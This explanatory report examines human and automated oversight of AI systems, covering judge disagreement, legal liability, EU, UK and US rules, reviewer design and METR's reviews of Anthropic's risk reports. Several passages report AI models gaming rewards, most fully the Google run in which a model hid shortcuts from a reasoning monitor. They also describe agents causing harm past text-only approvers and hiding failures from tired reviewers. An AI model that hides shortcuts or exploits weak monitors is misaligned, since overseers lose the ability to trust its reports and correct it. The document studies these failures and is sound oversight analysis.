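*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports a small test of how much the choice of judge matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored the responses of several AI models, and a Claude model rescored 250 of them with the same instructions. Both judges ranked seven models in the same order, so the ranking provides no evidence that either favoured its own maker's model.

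But on a secondary measure, Claude counted endorsements in 20.0% of the responses and GPT-4o in only 3.2%. A company that blocked every response with an endorsement would block about six times as many if it used Claude as the judge instead of GPT-4o. The judges' agreement on ranking is also limited reassurance, because both could be wrong.

Using models from different companies as approvers will not help much if they all lack the same information. In the second set of tasks Wu and colleagues used, the agent did harm in 62.7% to 94.1% of cases under each of five approvers that relied on text. These approvers came from several developers, but none received a report of what a command had done. A company would probably gain more from giving one approver such a report than from adding another approver that reads the same text.

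Checking becomes harder still if training rewards a model for satisfying the check. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent while features of the model's solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which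 suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the silent ones increased from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who relied on the model's admissions would have seen a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues fear something similar when tired people approve an agent's work and training then teaches the agent to hide its failures. Google's run shows that automated grading can also push a model towards concealment.

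One protection is to keep checking actions directly. Anthropic argues that its classifier can catch a model that hides its reasoning, as long as the action itself breaks a rule. Monitoring a model's reasoning could catch cases where the action looks harmless but the reasoning reveals a harmful aim. Google's result suggests that monitoring reasoning can lose its value if training penalises what the monitor finds.

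Developers also cannot yet confirm that a classifier is sound by examining its internal workings. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey attempts to do this and conclude that researchers still do not fully understand how AI models work. Organisations must therefore judge their classifiers mainly by testing them on cases where someone has established the right answer.

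Many of those answers come from people. Anthropic found its 52 real cases in sessions where an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. As auto mode takes over more decisions, people will refuse fewer actions, so fewer cases will come from refusals. Hospitals face a similar problem if radiologists stop writing reports on the X-rays that AI reads.

An organisation could ask staff to review a random sample of the actions its classifier allowed, but the result would depend on how well they spotted dangerous ones. The August testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. An organisation that relied on similar reviewers would estimate the classifier's miss rate at about 0.6%, when the real rate was 11%.

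## Who is legally answerable when oversight is automated

An automated approver that lets a harmful action through cannot pay compensation or explain itself to a court, so the law has to hold a company or a person responsible. This is usually the company that used the software. The law is less settled on whether the supplier shares the responsibility, and whether the company must also keep people watching the system.

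### Blaming the software or its supplier

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its website's chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

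Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

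The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. It found Air Canada liable because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, not because companies are always liable for what their software says. A company with good records of testing and monitoring might have had a better defence, so governance tools can affect who wins such a case even though they can't be defendants.

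*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, concerns whether the supplier is also liable. Derek Mobley says that more than 100 employers that used Workday's screening software rejected him. Workday replied that it was not his employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. She warned that treating software differently from human decision-makers could gut anti-discrimination law. In May 2025 she allowed a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, but neither ruling found that the software discriminated.

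Under this theory, the more a supplier's product decides, the greater the supplier's legal risk. Workday therefore has the same reason as employers covered by New York City's Local Law 144 to say that recruiters make the real decisions.

### What the EU AI Act asks of companies and people

The EU's AI Act requires companies to have people oversee high-risk systems, which include those used for credit assessment, such as the bank's loan model. These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the loan model and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

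The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own loan model is both. A bank that buys one becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the model or puts its own name on it.

The logging rule, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. The records must help identify risks and monitor the system in use.

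The oversight rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

The deployer has to find these people. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they need competence, training, authority and support.

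| Duty | Who must see to it | Could software do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system record events | Provider | Yes |
| Keep the logs for at least six months | Deployer | Yes |
| Tell applicants that the bank is using a high-risk system | Deployer | Yes |
| Monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities | Deployer | Largely, because the Act does not reserve these tasks for a person |
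| Understand, override and stop the system | People whom the deployer assigns | No |
| Confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Two people, separately | No |

These articles do not require a loan officer to approve each loan. Oversight has to be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy. A bank could plausibly let an automated approver release loan offers while trained staff monitor it and can stop it, but the bank could not name the approver as the overseer. Under Marino and Lane's plan, software would repair a system and release it again without human testing, but the bank would still need people to oversee the repaired version.

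Biometric identification has the strictest rule. If a camera system matches a passer-by to a name in a database, the deployer may not act on the match until two competent people have each verified it, and the system must log who they were. However, EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Police forces are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

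Before lenders first use a credit-scoring system, they must also assess its likely effect on fundamental rights, describe how people will oversee it and how applicants can complain, and send the results to the authorities. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire for this, including through an automated tool. Software may therefore help a bank describe its human oversight, but the bank must still provide that oversight.

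Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The provider or deployer, usually a company, is liable for the fine, rather than the employee who was monitoring the system.

### Why a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's duty concerning automation bias is the first EU rule to mention a cognitive bias by name. They found little in its drafting history to explain why lawmakers chose this one. The Act does not mention the opposite failing, algorithm aversion.

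The Act places the awareness duty on the provider, although many causes of automation bias lie with the deployer. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the bank deploying the system controls how many files the loan officer gets, how tired she is, what training she receives and whether she has to justify her decisions. A provider could put a warning about automation bias on every page and still have no influence over a manager who expects 200 decisions a day.

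Laux and Ruschemeier think interpretation can close the gap. Deployers must already assign competent, trained and supported people to oversight, and Laux and Ruschemeier read this as including a duty to address automation bias as far as the deployer controls its causes. They call this reading plausible, but a court might not adopt it.

A breach would be hard to prove in any case, because awareness is a state of mind. The natural evidence would be proof that the officer was biased, which one bad approval doesn't provide, since careful officers also make mistakes. Psychologists detect automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-creating those conditions for a lawsuit would usually cost too much. They think the most practical evidence is an expert's opinion on the officer's working conditions, supported by records such as the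 time she spent on each decision.

A court can't call a decision biased without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider says that women's selection rate should be at least 80% of men's. An employer interviews three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. The overseer could accept this result because she trusts the software too much, or because she thinks that a difference of one person among twenty doesn't show unfairness. EU anti-discrimination law depends heavily on context and doesn't bind her to the provider's figure, so the ratio alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

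This objection is weaker for mistakes with a clear right answer. If a bank regularly planted offers it knew were bad, it would know the correct answer in each case and have a long series of decisions to check, and a regulator could ask for the results. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the gold standard, but they doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. They mainly propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI.

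A provider that fears fines for automation bias could also overcorrect by designing its product to encourage people to overrule it. This would hurt the bank and its applicants when the officer rejected good recommendations.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives the applicant the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, she can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

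A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The EU's highest court limited this workaround in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a bank had refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ. She asked the agency to explain her score. It described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its customers made the decisions.

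The CJEU (2023) held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the bank could not give her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

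The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the credit agency, not just the lender. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scores.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a finding of fact about how banks behaved. A score that loan officers often departed from might not count as a decision. The bank's own logs could become evidence. If officers refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score looks decisive. The bank could reply that its officers checked each file and happened to agree with the score, but it would need records of those checks to be convincing.

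A bank can also satisfy the AI Act and still break Article 22, as Laux and Ruschemeier argue. It might buy a well-designed system, train its officers and warn them about automation bias, while the score continues to determine nearly every outcome. (They doubt that SCHUFA's own system counts as AI under the Act, so the reverse is possible too, with Article 22 covering a simple statistical score that the AI Act does not.)

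The court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case involving the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A company must describe, in a way the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied, and handing over a formula is not enough. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Software could generate such explanations for every refusal, as long as they reflect what the model did.

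A proposed reform of the GDPR would have weakened Article 22. A draft compromise among member states dropped that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital-rights campaigners.

### Looser rules in the United Kingdom

The UK inherited Article 22 but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with new rules under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

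A British bank can therefore let software refuse an ordinary loan application without fitting the refusal into one of the old exceptions. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A human now gets involved after the decision instead of before it, and only if the applicant asks. For lending, the practical difference from the EU may be smaller than it sounds, because the GDPR already permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract.

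Under either law, a company that believes a person is making its decisions might not offer these safeguards. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. It also looked at recruitment, where many employers described their tools as supporting decisions. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the ICO found that there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice. A candidate rejected by such a tool might never learn that she could ask for a person to review the decision.

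### American bank guidance

American bank regulators rely on supervising banks rather than on applicants' rights. From 2011 their main guidance was SR 11-7, which Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, describes as addressed to all supervised banks, regardless of size. Its replacement, SR 26-2, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance is not binding, but the Federal Reserve warns that supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to illegal, unsafe or unsound practices.

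A bank keeps this responsibility when it buys a model from a vendor. Under the guidance, sound practice is for the bank to validate the model and monitor its results, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. A bank that hires outsiders to do this work should also supervise them.

SR 26-2 offers less guidance on automated oversight. Its definition of a model leaves out software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, which seems to exclude a simple policy engine. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which seems to rule out an automated approver built on a language model. It could therefore cover the bank's loan model but neither of the programs that check it. The regulators expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools themselves.

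In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused credit applicants some protection by entitling them to the specific reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming a human overseer can protect the company instead of the public. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of a technological system by letting the blame fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened.

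In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors chose not to charge Uber but charged the car's human operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

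Vasquez was partly to blame. The investigators found that she had been watching a television programme on her phone and would probably have avoided the crash if she had been paying attention. They also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a system usually works. Uber could have foreseen that its operators would eventually stop paying attention.

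A bank could put its loan officer in a similar position. At 200 files in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. If she approves a ruinous loan that the AI recommended, the log will show her name and perhaps that she had the file open for 40 seconds. This is the kind of record that Laux and Ruschemeier would give to an expert. Someone who read only the log might conclude that she was careless, when her caseload suggests that the bank gave her an impossible job. If a log records the reviewer's name but not her workload or who set it, the blame will tend to fall on her rather than on the people above her.

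The AI Act offers some protection because it requires deployers to give their overseers authority and support. An officer who had neither could point to the bank's own breach, although she might still lose her job.

### Compensation without a reviewer

If reviewers catch few errors and sometimes take the blame for them, the law could stop relying on reviewers and make the company pay for the harm. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, so they did not have to wait for the criminal case. Many countries already make employers carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays injured workers without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault.

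The economic argument goes back to Guido Calabresi, who proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose the bank's software wrongly refuses 100 applicants a year, and each loses €500 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, for a total of €50,000. A reviewer who costs €60,000 and catches a tenth of the errors would prevent €5,000 of that loss, while better data that costs €20,000 and halves the errors would prevent €25,000. A bank that had to compensate every wrongly refused applicant would buy the data and not hire the reviewer, and the compensation would cover the applicants' remaining losses.

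The argument depends on wrongly refused applicants claiming compensation. If only one in ten does, the bank pays €5,000 a year. The better data would then save it €2,500 and cost €20,000, so the bank would have no financial reason to buy it. Most refused applicants cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake, so rights to an explanation matter even under a compensation system. The bank could manage without a reviewer for each loan, but a court or an ombudsman would still have to decide disputed claims.

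From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person must prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was negligent. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a wrongly refused loan. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in other cases involving AI. The applicant could still seek damages under the GDPR if she can show that the bank or the credit agency broke it and that this harmed her.

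This approach would be undermined if an approved compliance tool protected a firm from negligence suits, as O'Keefe and Frazier suggest it might. The firm would then have no reviewer and no duty to compensate for carelessness, so the applicant would bear the loss.

Insurance could make compensation more reliable, because a small lender might not be able to pay for a large failure. An insurer could also demand drift monitoring and logs, and charge banks without them more. But insurers depend on losses being mostly independent, and a faulty model that a hundred banks use could produce claims against all of them in the same week. Some insurers are already limiting their exposure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

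Money is also a poor remedy for some harms. A lender can refund a borrower who paid too much interest, but no payment can restore the time a man spent in a cell because police arrested him after a false facial recognition match. For decisions like that, preventing the error matters more than finding someone to pay for it, and the case for a human check depends on whether the check prevents errors.

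## What accountable human governance requires

A loan officer can stop a bad decision only if she understands the system well enough to recognise the mistake and has the power to change the result. She also needs time and skill, and she shouldn't gain anything by approving. These conditions make her oversight effective, but accountability also requires that she and the managers who chose the model and set her caseload owe somebody an explanation.

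### What has to go right

Gaube and colleagues divide an overseer's work into monitoring and intervening, and list three conditions for the first and two for the second. Suppose the bank's AI recommends a loan to a man who has just lost his job, and the only sign of this is a letter from his employer. For the officer to stop the loan:

1. The letter has to be in the file she sees, early enough to matter.
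2. She has to notice it among everything else on the screen.
3. She has to realise that the AI's estimate depends on a salary he no longer receives.
4. She needs the permission, expertise and willingness to act.
5. A workable intervention has to exist, such as holding the offer before it goes out.

The loan goes through if any one of the five conditions fails. If each condition holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones do, she stops 59% of such loans (0.9⁵). If a heavy caseload means she notices the letter only 20% of the time, the figure falls to 13%, and perfecting the other four conditions would raise it only to 20%. A bank that responds to a bad approval by making the override button clearer may not be fixing the condition that failed.

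The fourth condition often fails even when the officer has formal permission. The EDPS warns that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. Others feel unqualified to challenge it.

Experts can also lack power altogether. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and little engagement.

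### One officer or several layers

The two papers differ on how far oversight extends. The EDPS focuses on real-time oversight, because that is the last chance to intervene before a decision takes effect. Gaube and colleagues treat real-time oversight as one of at least three layers. In the systemic layer, people study results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce laws and contracts.

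The difference between real-time and systemic oversight of the loan model is clearest with fairness. An approval ratio of 0.75 isn't visible in any single file, so an officer could check every application carefully and never learn of it. Someone in the systemic layer would see it, but probably too late to help an applicant the bank refused last month. The bank needs both kinds of overseer, and it can't blame the real-time one for missing a pattern that appears only in totals.

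The EDPS wants systems to give operators confidence scores and a clear rationale for each decision. Gaube and colleagues are more sceptical of explanations, which don't guarantee that people understand a system or intervene reliably. The mixed results in the studies of people and AI working together support their caution.

The least demanding kind of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe is handover, in which a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches its limits. But the EDPS lists as a flawed assumption the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases, because many systems can't detect when a case is beyond their abilities. The bank could partly make up for this with simple rules, such as sending an officer every file in which the payslips contradict the declared income, regardless of the model's apparent confidence.

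When people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, a useful default from the EDPS is to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. A bank whose officers almost always follow the system's score would then plan its safeguards as if the officers had no part in the decision.

### Protecting independent judgement

Mitchell and colleagues have compiled the fullest list of ways to support overseers through software design and the organisation of work. They drew most of it from research on automation, attention and interface design, so the evidence often comes from work other than overseeing AI systems. They mark two items as their own new proposals.

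One item requires the officer to record her own view before she sees the AI's. The seven medical studies that used this order suggest that it would protect her from bad advice but could also make her ignore good advice. The record also shows how often the AI changed her mind and whether the change was an improvement.

The main drawback is the time it takes. If the reviewer has 200 files in an eight-hour day and needs 15 minutes to form her own view of each, she could get through only 32. Even if the bank required this for one file in ten, those 20 files would take five hours and leave her one minute for each of the others. The measure makes sense only if the bank also cuts her caseload or limits her to the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

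Software could also reduce overreliance on AI in less demanding ways, such as letting a reviewer decide whether and when to see the AI's answer, or asking her at high-stakes moments what evidence would change her mind. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, which gives vendors a reason to leave such features out.

Roles should be separated so that the person who approves an AI's output doesn't benefit from the approval. A loan officer on commission, for example, is a poor overseer of loan offers. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove productivity targets that reward fast approval. The case for this rests more on what is known about incentives than on trials with AI. Separating roles within a company might not be enough, because the lenders and recruiters whom the Joint Research Centre interviewed generally put their employer's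 interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they might still do so in another department.

The person using an AI agent is often also the person overseeing it. A developer who wants her program finished by Friday has a stake in approving the agent's next step, and redesigning her interface doesn't remove that stake. An organisation would have to bring in a second person to review consequential actions.

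### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Planting known errors among an officer's cases can show whether she is still checking, as planted commands did for the testers in Anthropic's August comparison. The test needs enough planted errors to give a precise result. If an officer catches 16 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the bank would learn little about her. If a team catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to 74–85%. Small numbers of planted errors are therefore better for judging a workload or a screen design than for judging one employee.

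The bank also has to make the planted files look like real mistakes and stop any offer that an officer wrongly approves. It should measure false alarms too, because an officer who fears missing a planted error can protect herself by refusing more good borrowers.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The bank would need to repeat the test to see whether any of these lowered the miss rate. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting tests for the agent, such as asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file to see whether it reports the file missing or invents a summary.

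### Rest, rotation and unaided practice

Breaks and shifts help with tiredness, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so rest alone won't fix a badly designed task. Rotation moves people between jobs, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same job, but a fresh reviewer knows less about the case. If an agent has worked on one company's loan application for a week, the next officer must learn what it has done before she can judge its plan.

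Unaided practice is meant to prevent the slower loss of skill that Bainbridge described, though there is little evidence on how much practice would be enough. One day a month without AI would take about 5% of an officer's working time. Practising on live applications could also harm applicants if the officer makes worse decisions without AI. She could instead assess old files and then check who repaid. This would give her the feedback that the Joint Research Centre's participants wanted, although the files would include only people the bank had lent to.

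Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, role separation, planted errors and audits keep working as an overseer's judgement gets worse, because they don't depend on her judgement at the moment of decision. A prompt that asks a tired officer to think harder relies on judgement that fatigue has already weakened. A bank that can fund only a few measures therefore has a good reason to start with the caseload and the roster.

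### Reviewing plans instead of single steps

People can also focus on reviewing the agent's plan, since Claude Code users seem to engage more with plans than with single permission requests. An officer who reads "verify income, request one missing payslip, prepare an offer of up to €10,000" can object to the limit before the agent starts. She would find it much harder to reconstruct the plan from thirty separate requests.

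But an agent may depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose limiting what it may do without approval and requiring explicit verification before it takes a consequential step. They also recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. This suits drafts and other reversible work, but not offers that applicants have already received.

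Later, an auditor can compare the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. Software could do much of this comparison. Before the officer sees the batch, software could also check properties that need no judgement, such as whether every offer is within the limit.

### The cost of watching reviewers

Several items in the inventory measure the overseer. Software can record how long she spends on each review and how often she disagrees with the AI. If her reviews get shorter while her approval rate stays the same, or if she spends no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones, her attention may be slipping. A falling rate of disagreement is harder to interpret, because it could also mean that the AI has improved. Planting errors and checking whether she catches them could help the bank tell the difference.

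The two untested proposals are also measurements. One tracks whether the overseer asks for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether the agent's style changes as she tires, for instance whether its plans become more confident and easier to skim. Such a change might reveal that training has taught the agent to exploit tired reviewers, which is so far only a hypothesis.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all this is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. The measures can also become meaningless once people know about them. If the bank requires at least three minutes on each file, an officer can open one and leave her desk. In the log, she would appear more careful than a colleague who read the file properly in two minutes.

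The bank could reduce these problems by reporting results for teams and keeping individual records away from the managers who decide pay. But that makes it harder to find the one officer who approves everything. Mitchell and colleagues leave the right balance to further research. They also mention using guardian agents to detect when a person's oversight is getting worse and alert that person. Software would then keep the person who oversees it under continuous surveillance.

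### Appeals by the people affected

The measures in the inventory all concern overseers and their organisations, but a refused applicant may know something they don't, such as that the debt on her credit record belongs to someone with the same name. An appeal lets her provide that information after every earlier check has failed.

Appeals catch only some errors. Suppose a bank refuses loans to 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and ten of those 100 appeal. A reviewer who corrects eight of the ten has a good record, but 92 people who were wrongly refused still have no loan. People who were lent too much don't appeal, at least until they are in trouble. People with time, confidence and help with forms are also more likely to appeal, so the cases that reach the reviewer are a poor sample of the mistakes.

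The reviewer can do much more good by tracing each reversal to its cause. If three of the eight happened because the software misread payslips from one employer, the bank can find everyone else who works there. To do this, she needs the power to reopen other cases and to report the fault to someone who can fix it. She should also have taken no part in the original refusal.

People sometimes object to the rule itself. Students graded by Ofqual's algorithm could dispute individual grades, but many objected to a method that tied their results to their school's history. Public protests led the government to drop the algorithm's A-level grades four days after they were published, which the advisory group had no power to do. Applicants refused by a bank would find it much harder to organise, because they rarely know one another.

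### How outside review works in practice

Everyone inside a company depends on it, so accountable governance also needs an outside reviewer who can examine the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It argues that this risk is low, partly because the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm in many cases.

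Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached the same verdict for different reasons. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

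How long the verdict lasts depends partly on the reasons for it. Effective safeguards might still work on the next model, but a verdict based on limited capability doesn't carry over to a more capable one. Similarly, if a validator approves the bank's loan model only because the loans are small, that approval doesn't justify using it for mortgages.

The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have too favourable an impression of the monitoring, and would have to take METR's word for the correction.

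Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed before publication. They describe the review as relatively lightweight because the internal report was their only evidence. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because a reviewer who hopes for continued access may soften a criticism in advance.

Five days before METR published the review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess. It also says it can't publish everything because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

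Greater access did not make the evidence public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

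Cotra, who has worked on a METR investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can, rather than only a verdict, so that outside scientists can form their own views. Without that evidence, outsiders can hardly tell a rigorous reviewer from a friendly one. This problem applies to METR too, as long as companies decide what it may show.

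Gyges (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

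METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But METR can only report that Anthropic's monitoring is weak. It can't order Anthropic to improve it, whereas a bank supervisor can act against unsafe practices. Persuasion does sometimes work, though. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February report, and expected Anthropic to change the public version broadly as the update described.

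The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may well find mistakes that people missed, but it can't serve as the independent reviewer because Anthropic trained it and the assessment is about models like it.

### Dividing the work on the loan model

Before the bank divides up these tasks, someone must decide whether it should use the model, as in the first stage of Green's approval process. The bank could then assign a named person and a deputy to each role. The model owner would be the manager responsible for the loan model's results.

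| Task | Who acts | Who must know | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | A tool records every score, model version and override | The head of model operations, if records are missing | The head of model operations |
| Drift alerts | A tool raises the alert; the analyst on duty looks for the cause | The model owner, and the credit committee if the cause is still unknown after a week | The model owner |
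| Choice of fairness metric | The credit committee, after software shows whom each option would approve or refuse | The board, the regulator and the public | The committee's chair |
| Threshold changes | The credit committee; a tool blocks any change it has not approved | Validators and loan officers, before the change takes effect | The committee's chair |
| Shutdown | A tool or the analyst on duty pauses the model; the chief risk officer decides whether to restart it | Loan officers, waiting applicants and, where the law requires it, the supplier and the regulator | The chief risk officer |
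| Appeals | A reviewer who took no part in the refusal | The applicant, and the credit committee when a reversal reveals a wider fault | The head of appeals, who reports to the board |

Each row has one person in the last column. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found that responsibility could become diffuse between two designated overseers. Two people at the bank can share the work, but one of them should know that the board will hold her responsible if it isn't done.

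Loan officers don't appear in the last column because they control none of these tasks. An officer would still have to explain her own overrides, and the EU's AI Act would require the bank to give her the training, authority and support to make them.

Stopping the model is deliberately easier than restarting it. An unnecessary pause usually costs the bank a day's business, while a faulty model may refuse good borrowers until somebody intervenes. The analyst should be able to pause the model without asking permission, and without losing a bonus if the alarm proves false.

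Pausing the model works only if the bank can lend without it. Ten officers who each look at 200 recommendations a day handle 2,000 applications. If each application takes 15 minutes without the model, they could assess only 320 in an eight-hour day, and the other 1,680 applicants would have to wait. The bank should decide beforehand which applicants go first, and its officers need enough recent practice at assessing applications unaided.

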